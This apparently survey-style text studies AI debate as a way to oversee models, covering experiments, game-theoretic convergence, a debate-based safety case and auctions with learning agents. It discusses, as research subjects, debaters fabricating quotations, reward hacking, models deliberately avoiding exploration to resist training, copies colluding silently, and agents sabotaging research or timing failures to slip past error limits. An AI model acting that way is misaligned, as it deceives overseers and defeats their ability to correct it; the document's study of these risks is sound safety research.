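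The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. If half the assigned answers are true, the consultant's chance of convincing the judge is higher by 2 × accuracy − 1 when it argues for a true one. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 48.75% of the time after consultancy, so the consultant would have convinced them 2.5 percentage points more often by lying, a difference small enough to be chance. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described earlier experiments whose AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If that judge believed true and false answers equally often, it would be right half the time and wouldn't reward honesty, so debate could beat this baseline without being very good.

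### Early experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which were mixed. Debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

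Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got debate to work with language models, again with a hidden text. They made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model found most convincing. Both human and AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. The debaters also improved more at defending correct answers than at defending wrong ones. This matters for incentives because it means the true side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill.

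*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and its lead over consultancy was smaller.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A proposer writes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. The critic can take either side, and both debaters can win the same debate. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

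Judges were scored on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two it made no measurable difference, though the tests could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

A proposer's incentive to be right is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions. The table shows how these rates changed when the judge saw the critic's opening statement as well as the solution. The last column shows the change in that difference.

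| Debaters, then judge | Task | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +1.8 points | −35.0 points | +36.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
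| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

The changes are large in the first three rows and within the noise in the last two. Later rebuttals made little difference in the three successful pairings, where judges who read a full debate gave the same verdict as judges who read only the critic's opening at least 94% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the incentive to be honest. The proposers were trying to solve the problems, so their wrong solutions were honest mistakes rather than lies designed to get past a critic. Right and wrong solutions also tend to come from different problems, and the harder ones may be more difficult to judge for other reasons.

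### Keeping the answers that win

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitates the pressure of training without changing any model, by generating many answers and keeping the ones that win. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination, and its probability of answering "yes, the solution is right" was the proposer's payoff. From these results, the researchers could work out which solutions the proposer would keep if it chose its best of ten, and do the same separately for the critic. They measured whether the selected solutions were right, because this shows what the payoffs encourage more directly than the judge's accuracy does.

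Without a critic, the result depended on the task. Selecting for high scores raised accuracy by about 20 points on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older version of the same test. On programming problems, the selected solutions convinced the judge more often but were right less often. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on the programming problems and on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. A rebuttal from the proposer helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs.

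Selecting the critic's best arguments made no significant difference overall. This is surprising because the theorems rely on Bob finding something close to his best reply, yet an ordinary critic did about as well here. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the question settled, because the sample was small and picking the strongest critiques from a limited pool added noise. A follow-up comment on the post reported that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings, so the critic may have been useful mainly as a source of second opinions.

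In one published example, the judge sided with two critiques that reached opposite conclusions, although both had miscalculated. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network. When the centre has just two neighbours, the formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and each attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time. The calculation in one critique also gave 6, and the critique endorsed the formula, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. The calculation in another gave 4, and that critique rejected the formula, which reduced the proposer's chance to zero.

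Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The program was wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but the critic won with a false calculation that the judge missed. A critic trained on verdicts like this would learn to state numbers confidently and might not learn to check them.

### Why the results differ

Debate's early success came partly from experiments in which the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Every accurate quotation gave the judge new information, as with the verifiable evidence discussed earlier, and debate's advantage is smaller when the judge can read the story too. But Elasky and colleagues found large gains without hiding anything from their judges, and Carro and colleagues' human judges also improved without a hidden source.

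The gap in skill between debater and judge is a more promising explanation, provided the skill measured is telling right solutions from wrong ones. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, but debate didn't help. Debate helped a lot with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved only 8.5 points more than its judge. Whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones did predict success, and in the two failed pairings the critic was no better.

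They then replaced the judge in the successful Qwen pairing with a model as large as the debaters. The gain from debate fell from 14 points to about 3, because the larger judge scored much higher than the original without a critic (81 versus 69) but only slightly higher with one (84 versus 83).

The judge also has to check what the critic tells it. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed after full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its reviewed correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when it also heard a critic, whose view it treated as testimony to summarise. A similar lack of checking may explain why Carro and colleagues' weaker AI judges often failed to benefit from much stronger debaters, but that experiment didn't measure checking.

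Task type alone can't explain the split, because programming appears among both the successes and the failures. It may matter because it affects what the critic can show. On five of Arcadia Alignment's ten programming questions, selecting stronger critiques improved accuracy, and these critiques more often identified an input on which the program failed. On another question, no critic could find such an input, and selecting the most damaging critiques made accuracy worse. On the Lean proofs, giving the proposer more time to think helped more than debate did. A critic who suspects a flaw but can't locate it is in the same position as Bob facing an obfuscated argument, and a judge who rewards the most damaging critique will then reward bluffing.

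Some of the disagreement between papers probably comes from their prompts and baselines. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge in the successful Qwen pairing simpler instructions, the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 7. The original instructions had made the judge worse at assessing a proposer on its own, so debate looked better by comparison. The explanation based on the critic's skill and the judge's checking is still tentative, because one experiment had only five pairings and the other had only 28 questions.

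### What assigned sides leave out

When the experimenter assigns the sides, the true side's win rate shows whether the truth is easier to defend, but not whether a debater free to choose would answer honestly. Even if the true side wins most debates, there can be questions on which a debater does better by lying, as in the earlier example of truths that sound absurd.

Assigning sides also means that the debater arguing for the true answer isn't always being honest, because it may not believe that answer. If the model is wrong about a question, the copy defending the false answer is the one arguing for what it believes. The experiment would then count a win for the true answer as a win for honesty, even though a debater free to choose would have argued for the false one.

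The model may also argue poorly for false answers because it was trained to be truthful. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument, because such models might otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words. A debater rewarded only for winning could become much better at arguing for false answers, so w may fall during training even if the judge stays the same.

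Letting the debaters choose what to argue solves part of the problem. In one version of the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, one debater picked its answer and the other had to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues let both debaters speak freely. Arcadia Alignment let its proposer speak freely but told its critic never to concede. However, none of these debaters had learned from earlier verdicts which answers the judge rewards. A model that answers honestly because its developer trained it to be helpful may stop after a few thousand debates in which a lie would have won.

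## Whether self-play reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees in the earlier sections apply to a trained model only if training ends near an equilibrium. A classical result for zero-sum games shows that if both players learn well enough from repeated play, their average behaviour over training is close to an equilibrium. But a developer normally deploys the latest version of a model, which can be far from equilibrium even when the average is close.

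### Regret and average play

A player's regret is how much more it would have scored by playing its best fixed strategy throughout. Suppose Alice plays rock ten times, while Bob plays paper six times and scissors four times. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, she scores −2. Playing scissors every time would have scored 6, so her regret is 8, or 0.8 per round.

In general, let x_t be Alice's strategy in round t, and let u_t(x) be what strategy x would have earned in that round. After T rounds, her regret is:

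Reg(T) = max over x of [u_1(x) + ... + u_T(x)] − [u_1(x_1) + ... + u_T(x_T)]

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, Reg(T)/T, shrinks to zero as T grows.

Suppose Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game and each has average regret at most δ. Let A(x, y) be Alice's expected payoff when she plays x and Bob plays y, and let V be her average payoff over all rounds. To play her average strategy x̄, Alice picks a past round at random and plays what she played then. Bob's average strategy ȳ is defined the same way from his past play.

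1. No fixed strategy would have earned Alice more than V + δ per round. Facing Bob's past strategies in turn pays the same on average as facing ȳ, so A(x, ȳ) ≤ V + δ for every x.
2. Bob's average payoff is −V, so the same reasoning gives A(x̄, y) ≥ V − δ for every y.
3. Putting ȳ into step 2 gives A(x̄, ȳ) ≥ V − δ. Together with step 1, this means A(x, ȳ) ≤ A(x̄, ȳ) + 2δ, so Alice can't gain more than 2δ by abandoning x̄.
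4. Putting x̄ into step 1 gives A(x̄, ȳ) ≤ V + δ. Together with step 2, this means Bob can't gain more than 2δ either.

The average strategies therefore form a 2δ-equilibrium. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a slightly more general version, in which the players may have different regrets and the shortfall is the sum of their average regrets. Neither player needs to know the rules of the game or anything about the other. If a protocol has only honest approximate equilibria, two no-regret debaters will be honest on average.

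### Why the latest strategy can go round in circles

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is a standard no-regret method. It gives each strategy a weight and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on what that strategy would have earned.

Suppose a model learns rock-paper-scissors by playing a copy of itself, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. After each round, it multiplies the weight of each strategy by 4^u, where u is what that strategy would have earned on average. It starts by playing rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this mixture, rock earns 0, paper earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and scissors earns −0.4. The new weights are 0.6 for rock, 0.2 × 4^0.4 = 0.35 for paper and 0.2 × 4^−0.4 = 0.11 for scissors. In the second round, the model plays rock 56% of the time, paper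 33% and scissors 11%. By the third round, paper has overtaken rock, which makes scissors profitable, and the cycle continues.

The table's last two columns show how much an opponent could earn per round with the best reply to the model's current strategy and to its average strategy so far. Both would be 0 at equilibrium, where the model plays each move a third of the time.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply to current strategy | Best reply to average strategy |
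|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 6% | 78% | 16% | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 6% | 3% | 91% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.11 |

The average strategy gets closer to equilibrium, while the current strategy moves further away with each cycle. We couldn't see this from the model's score, because it scores exactly 0 in every round against a copy of itself.

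Learners that adjust continuously circle the equilibrium without moving outward. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a broad family of such learners keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. Learners that adjust in steps overshoot a little each time. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), multiplicative weights is bound to drift towards the boundary, where some strategies have almost no probability, even if the equilibrium mixes all of them. The drift also occurs when players respond to the moves they see instead of to exact probabilities. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play then concentrates on single moves, whereas the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors gives all three moves equal probability.

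A debate can have the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a debater can spend its time on ordinary argument, making up quotations, or checking its opponent's quotations. Made-up quotations beat ordinary argument, and checking beats made-up quotations. Ordinary argument beats checking, because the checker finds nothing wrong and has no time left to make its own case. If these three strategies correspond to rock, paper and scissors, in that order, a developer who stops training after round 5 will deploy a model that makes up quotations 78% of the time.

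### When a debate protocol would cycle

If honesty is a dominant strategy, multiplicative weights doesn't cycle. Suppose each round multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(ηu), where η is the learning rate and u is the strategy's expected payoff, and honesty earns at least m more than lying whatever the opponent does. Each round then shrinks the ratio of lying's weight to honesty's by a factor of at least e^(ηm). In the earlier example, honesty raised a debater's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, which is 0.04 in reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, a debater that starts by lying half the time would need about 1,150 rounds to get down to lying 1% of the time. This assumes the debater knows the expected payoffs exactly. If it sees only wins and losses, it would need many debates per round to estimate them. The calculation still supports Li and colleagues' claim that dominant strategies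 are easier to train for.

Prover-estimator debate is more prone to cycling. For example, if a subclaim is true 75% of the time and Alice has learned to bet that Bob's estimates are too low, his best reply is to say 100%. She then does better to bet that they are too high, which makes 0% his best reply. The consistency test penalises some of these swings, but the bet alone is stable only at a balance between the two sides.

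Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Guo, Mu and Yang (2024), in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm*, analyse the extreme case, in which one player uses multiplicative weights and the other plays an exact best reply every round. They prove that, under some technical conditions, play in games whose equilibrium mixes all the strategies eventually repeats the same cycle forever. The cycle no longer drifts to the boundary, and the second player's average strategy over one cycle is exactly an equilibrium strategy, but the first player, who corresponds to Alice, never settles. If debate training behaves similarly, extra updates for Bob would stop the cycle from growing but would not end it.

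The harm from cycling depends on what the protocol guarantees. Suppose Alice gives wrong answers at most 1% of the time in every approximate equilibrium. Her average strategy chooses one of her past versions at random for each question, so its error rate is the average of theirs. If that average is at most 1%, no more than one version in ten can be wrong more than 10% of the time, though the latest version could be among them.

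A developer could avoid this risk by storing every version and choosing one at random for each question. The theorem's guarantee would then apply to the deployed system, though some questions would go to weaker early versions. Averaging the networks' weights would take less storage, but a network with average weights doesn't necessarily behave like the average of the networks.

### Methods that make the latest strategy converge

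A method has last-iterate convergence if its latest strategy, and not just the average of its strategies over all rounds, approaches equilibrium. Methods usually achieve this by counting the most recent payoffs twice, on the assumption that the opponent's next move will resemble its last one. Researchers call these methods optimistic.

How quickly optimistic learning converges depends on the method. With optimistic gradient descent-ascent, the most the players could gain by deviating from their latest strategies after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights has better regret bounds but can be far slower to settle. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, show that for any small number δ there is a game with two strategies per player in which the latest strategies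 are still far from equilibrium after 1/δ rounds. In their example, one strategy does better for a long time and builds a large lead in total payoff. When the opponent changes strategy and the other strategy becomes better, the old lead takes so long to wear off that play overshoots the equilibrium. Methods in which old payoffs lose their influence don't have this problem.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach. Each player privately runs an ordinary learning method but plays the running average of the strategies it produces. The latest strategy played is therefore that average, so it converges whenever the average does.

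The private method needs the payoff a strategy would have earned against the opponent's private strategy, which nobody played. It can calculate this by subtraction. Suppose a strategy earns 0.3 against the average of Bob's private strategies over three rounds, and would have earned 0.1 and 0.2 against the first two. It would then have earned 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6 against the third. With this calculation, the distance from equilibrium after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The method requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy and a way to compute the average strategy. Debate payoffs are linear if a strategy is a list of probabilities, but not if it is the weights of a neural network.

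### How many rounds it would take

For payoffs between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues quote a standard bound on the total regret of multiplicative weights, √(T ln N / 2), where N is the number of strategies. For payoffs between −1 and 1, this gives an average regret of at most:

√(2 ln N / T)

In the earlier two-level example of prover-estimator debate, both debaters had to be within about 0.0005 of their best payoffs to guarantee 84% accuracy. By the proof above, each player's average regret must then be at most half of that, or 0.00025. Setting the bound equal to 0.00025 and solving for T gives:

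T = 2 ln N / 0.00025² ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 × ln N

Optimistic methods need far fewer rounds. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, bounds the two players' combined regret by 4 ln N + 1 when each has N strategies. This bound doesn't grow with time, so the players need about 8,000 × ln N + 2,000 rounds.

| Strategies available to each player | Ordinary method | Optimistic method |
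|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 million rounds | 7,500 rounds |
| 2^1,000 (every message of 1,000 bits, or about 20 words) | 22 billion | 5.5 million |
| 2^1,000,000 (one such message for each of 1,000 questions) | 22 trillion | 5.5 billion |

These figures illustrate worst-case bounds and don't predict how long training would take. Still, *Hedging in games* (2020) proves that the regret of ordinary multiplicative weights can grow like √T even in games with two strategies per player, so the gap between the two columns isn't only due to loose analysis.

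Both columns also assume that after each round the players learn what every strategy would have earned. A debater learns only how the judge responded to what it said. For players with only that feedback, Cai, Luo and colleagues prove that the latest strategy's distance from equilibrium after T rounds shrinks roughly like (N/T)^(1/5), the fastest rate they know of. If we ignore constants and logarithms, getting within 0.0005 of equilibrium takes about N × 3.2 × 10^16 rounds. The number of rounds is now proportional to N itself, so even learning to choose among 20-word messages would take too many rounds to be feasible.

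Language models don't learn about each message separately. A model that loses a debate because of one made-up quotation probably becomes less likely to make up others. This may make training much faster than the bounds suggest, but then the theorems no longer describe the training.

### Playing without a list of strategies

Multiplicative weights also has to update every weight in every round, which is impossible with 2^1,000 of them. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) replace the weights with an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. They consider an AI model a natural candidate for this role.

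An exact oracle isn't enough to keep regret low. If Alice always played the best reply to Bob's past moves in rock-paper-scissors, he could work out her next move and beat it every time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method with only an exact oracle can avoid regret that grows like √N. Adding random noise to each strategy's total before the oracle picks the highest solves this by preventing the opponent from predicting the choice. One call to this noisy oracle per round keeps regret to the order of √(T ln N), about the same as multiplicative weights.

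This removes the work of going through all N strategies, but not the factor of ln N in the number of rounds. Chen and colleagues also count each call to the oracle as a single step, however hard the answer is to find, which assumes away a problem that debate was supposed to deal with. If Alice makes an obfuscated argument, Bob's best reply might be to point to a flaw that he can't feasibly find.

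They also added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Each debate was about one of 100 reading-comprehension questions and lasted up to five rounds. Only the debaters could see the text. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. In one variant, the researchers added noise to the probabilities they showed the debaters. In another, they made the debaters' choice of words more random, and in a third they did both. The third variant raised the share of correct verdicts the most (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test).

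That is weak evidence, because it is the best of three comparisons and part of the gain came from the judge abstaining less often. The experiment also didn't test the theorem, because nobody trained the debaters and nothing in the set-up searched for the best reply to all of an opponent's past play.

### What neural networks add

Suppose a judge accepts a confident assertion 55% of the time, a half-finished proof 40% of the time and a complete proof 70% of the time. A debater that relies on assertions would do better with complete proofs. But training changes a network's weights a little at a time, and the debater's first attempts would be half-finished proofs, which earn less reward than assertions. The debater could get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers its reward even though a large one would raise it.

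If both debaters are stuck like this, they are in a local equilibrium. The theorem about regret doesn't cover this case, because it compares a player's results with every strategy, near or far. UK AISI notes that learning theory guarantees results close to the optimum only for convex problems, which are roughly those where step-by-step improvement can't get stuck. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that simple gradient training can cycle in a large class of non-convex games, and also describes spurious equilibria.

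Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Suppose a debater has one chance in 10 million of producing the rebuttal that would expose a certain lie. In a million debates where that lie comes up, the rebuttal has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once. Until it does, the lie wins and training doesn't push either debater to change. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that language models need to be deliberately encouraged to try new behaviour, and that it is unclear whether current training gets the full benefit of trial and error.

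A model might also deliberately avoid trying some arguments. If it expects training to reinforce whatever wins, it can protect its current behaviour by never trying a different kind of argument that would win. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, conclude that this is a possible failure of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable language models.

The two debaters may be copies of one model, so they could both withhold the same argument without communicating. Normally, the chance to win more by breaking ranks deters collusion. It doesn't help here, because training can't reinforce using the argument if neither debater ever tries it.

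### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and three colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection. In that time it does one or two weeks' worth of human work and produces something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

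The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

Most of the theory in the earlier sections supports the second claim. The first claim lets a developer apply that theory to a trained model. It requires only an approximate equilibrium, because reaching an exact one is intractable. The equilibrium must be global because two dishonest debaters could be in a local one, where neither would gain from a small change. It is between the models' overall debating strategies, not their moves in a single debate.

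For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues want a proof that the protocol gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate, in which a judge would consider every argument and counterargument. They would also run trial debates on questions with known answers to check whether human judges make systematic errors.

For the third, the company would keep debating the agent's actions and retraining it with the same rewards during deployment. If the training objective were perfect, the total loss over T steps, compared with an aligned agent, would be at most on the order of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining. The bound is useful only if no single mistake can cause a very large loss.

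The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage takes. Suppose a run has 100 actions, at most 1% of actions are bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions in the same run. If the bad actions fell at random, the chance of sabotage in any one run would be less than one in ten million. But UK AISI warns that an advanced model might choose when to fail. Over 10,000 runs, it could take 10,000 bad actions without exceeding the 1% limit, enough to sabotage 1,000 runs. Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the datacentre to make this coordination harder, though they acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

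*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including this line of work, for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to think about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly tried to justify a system once it exists. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which includes retraining during deployment, but most of the sketch's evidence for the first claim would come after training.

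That evidence is also the least complete:

| What the developer must show | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can be in an approximate equilibrium | A mathematical proof |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable |
| Training could find a global equilibrium in a practical amount of time | Fast algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as a table, which they call weak evidence |
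| The main remaining danger is that models deliberately avoid exploring | None; they call this "mostly a hunch" |
| The models aren't avoiding exploration | Several ideas for tests, none of them established |

The second row needs care in self-play because, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, a model's average reward against a copy of itself stays the same whether it is improving, cycling or stuck. The developer would have to test new versions against old ones, or against opponents trained separately. The third row is weak because a table for debate would need a row for every strategy. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the table is no help when there are 2^1,000 strategies.

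Buhl and colleagues also have no good evidence that training won't stop at a local optimum. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, includes the open questions of whether theory can detect this and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to honesty. UK AISI also lists as a question for experiments whether training reliably reaches equilibrium.

Proposed tests for avoided exploration include training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and generating many answers from a trusted model to see what the debaters might have missed. A third test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward falls significantly, Bob has found a reply that earlier training missed. This test comes closest to the definition of an equilibrium. It would easily catch the cycling model, because an opponent trained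 against the frozen version from round 14 would soon learn to play paper and win 0.95 points per round.

A debate protocol with a small incentive margin would be harder to test. In the two-level example, Alice's payoff from an obfuscated argument had a standard deviation of about 0.27 per debate, so it takes about 1.1 million debates to reduce the 95% margin of error on her average payoff to 0.0005. The test can also miss a problem, because Alice's reward will hold steady if Bob gets stuck or avoids the same arguments she does.

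## Mechanisms built for agents that learn

A bidder in a second-price auction can work out that she should bid her true value, but companies that buy advertising space on web pages usually leave the bidding to programs that learn what to bid from the results of thousands of auctions. Economists and computer scientists have studied how familiar mechanisms work when such programs replace exact optimisers, and how to design mechanisms that suit the programs.

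### A truthful auction with learning bidders

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, consider two users who each tell their own bidding program what an item is worth to them. The programs then compete in a long series of second-price auctions for identical items. Both learn by multiplicative weights, and neither may bid more than the value its user reported.

Suppose the values are £1 and 50p. Exact optimisers would bid those amounts, so the first would win every auction and pay 50p. In simulations, the first program does win almost every auction, but it pays only about 27p on average. The price falls in three stages:

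1. At first, both programs bid more or less at random. The second program sometimes wins, mostly with its higher bids, so the weights on those bids grow a little.
2. When the first program bids less than 50p, it sometimes loses an auction that it could have won at a profit. The weights on its low bids shrink, and soon it almost always bids more than 50p.
3. From then on, the second program loses whatever it bids. Every bid earns zero, so every weight stays the same and the program stops learning.

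The second program therefore keeps bidding anywhere from zero to 50p. Its early wins raise its average bid slightly above the 25p expected if all these bids were equally likely. Bidding 50p is still a dominant strategy, because no other bid ever does better. But against an opponent who always bids more than 50p, the other bids do just as well, so the program gets no feedback that favors the truthful one.

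Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the price ends up below the second-highest value whenever the two values differ. They contrast this with an earlier result in which the programs learn to bid truthfully after a long period of random bidding. Presumably this works because the random period tests each program's bids against low bids as well as high ones.

The low price gives users a reason to lie to their own programs. Suppose a user who values the item at 40p faces the program with a value of 50p. If she reports 40p, her program almost always loses, but if she reports £1, it almost always wins and pays about 27p, so she gains about 13p per auction. Against an exact optimiser, the same lie would cost her 10p per auction, because she would pay 50p.

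The result is reversed in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. If the first program wins with bids of 30p, the second can profit by bidding 31p, so it keeps receiving useful feedback until the price reaches about 50p. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if play settles down, the user with the higher value wins and pays roughly the second-highest value. Users then have almost nothing to gain by lying to their programs, although exact optimisers would not bid their true values in this auction.

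The proof covers mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Multiplicative weights and many other standard no-regret methods are mean-based. But low regret alone doesn't guarantee a fair price. Suppose both users value the item at £1, and their programs always bid the same amount as each other, choosing 0, 46p, 64p and 73p equally often. A coin toss decides each tie, so each program earns about 27.1p per auction. The table shows what one of them would earn by switching to a fixed bid.

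| Fixed bid just above | Auctions won | Profit per win | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4 | £1 | 25p |
| 46p | 2 in 4 | 54p | 27p |
| 64p | 3 in 4 | 36p | 27p |
| 73p | 4 in 4 | 27p | 27p |

No fixed bid would earn either program more than 27.1p on average, so neither has any regret, but the seller receives only 46p on average for an item that both users value at £1. Economists call such a pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium. Mean-based learners can't converge to this one, but they can still keep prices low in other auctions. For a first-price auction of two advertising slots, Kolumbus and Nisan calculate that users who choose their reports strategically would keep 89% of the total value, compared with 67% in the Nash equilibrium.

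### How a seller can exploit a learner

A seller who knows that a buyer is learning can also change the rules as the buyer learns. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, restated here with 1,200 rounds and prices in pounds. In each round, the item is worth £25 to the buyer with probability 1/2, and £50 or £100 with probability 1/4 each. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of £25 per round, or £30,000 in total.

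Instead, the seller lets the buyer either bid £100 or stay out. A buyer who bids gets the item free in the first 600 rounds and pays £100 for it in the last 600. The buyer keeps a separate tally for each value and continues bidding as long as bidding has earned more in total than staying out.

| Value of the item | Gain in each free round | Loss in each paid round | When the buyer stops bidding |
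|---|---|---|---|
| £25 | £25 | £75 | After round 800 |
| £50 | £50 | £50 | After round 1,200 |
| £100 | £100 | £0 | Never |

From round 601 to round 800, the buyer pays £100 every time, which earns the seller £20,000. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer pays £100 about half the time, which earns another £20,000. The seller therefore makes £40,000, a third more than with the best fixed price. The buyer still has no regret, because no fixed bid would have earned more. Braverman and colleagues prove that with more options and careful timing, a seller can take nearly the whole value of the items, here £60,000, from any mean-based learner, even if she doesn't know how likely each value is.

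If the buyer never bids more than its value, the seller can't take everything, but she can still earn more than with a fixed price. She could accept only bids of £50 or more for the first 400 rounds and then accept £25 as well, charging the buyer its bid each time. A buyer who values the item at £100 should switch to £25 after round 400. But by then bidding £50 has earned the buyer so much more than bidding £25 would have that it keeps bidding £50 until the end, and the seller makes £35,000.

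A better learning method protects the buyer by comparing its results with what it would have earned by behaving as if the item were worth less. In the first example, a buyer with a value of £50 would notice that it would have made a profit by copying what it did when its value was £25, which was to stop buying after round 800. Braverman and colleagues prove that against this method the seller can't do noticeably better than with the best fixed price.

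The same slowness could affect a developer who corrects a fault in a debate judge halfway through training. Suppose a debater gained 0.25 points per debate from made-up quotations for 600 debates, then lost 0.75 points per debate for them after the correction. A mean-based learner would keep making them up for another 200 debates, until the losses cancelled the earlier gains. Reinforcement learning usually updates on recent debates, so the delay might be shorter, but the order of rewards can still matter as well as their final values.

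### Regret conditions in place of a common prior

Mechanism design usually relies on a common prior, meaning that the designer and the agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each state of the world is. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) replaces this assumption with conditions on regret. In its main example, a drug company designs a clinical trial and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. The company wants every drug approved, while the regulator wants to approve only the good ones. Both believe that a third of drugs are good.

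| What the company does | Drugs approved |
|---|---|
| Runs no trial | None, because most drugs are bad |
| Runs a trial that only good drugs pass | 1 in 3 |
| Runs a trial that every good drug and half the bad ones pass | 2 in 3 |

In the last row, half the drugs that pass are good, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them. If only a quarter of all drugs were good, 40% of those that passed would be good, and the regulator would reject them all. The company therefore has to know what share of all drugs the regulator believes are good.

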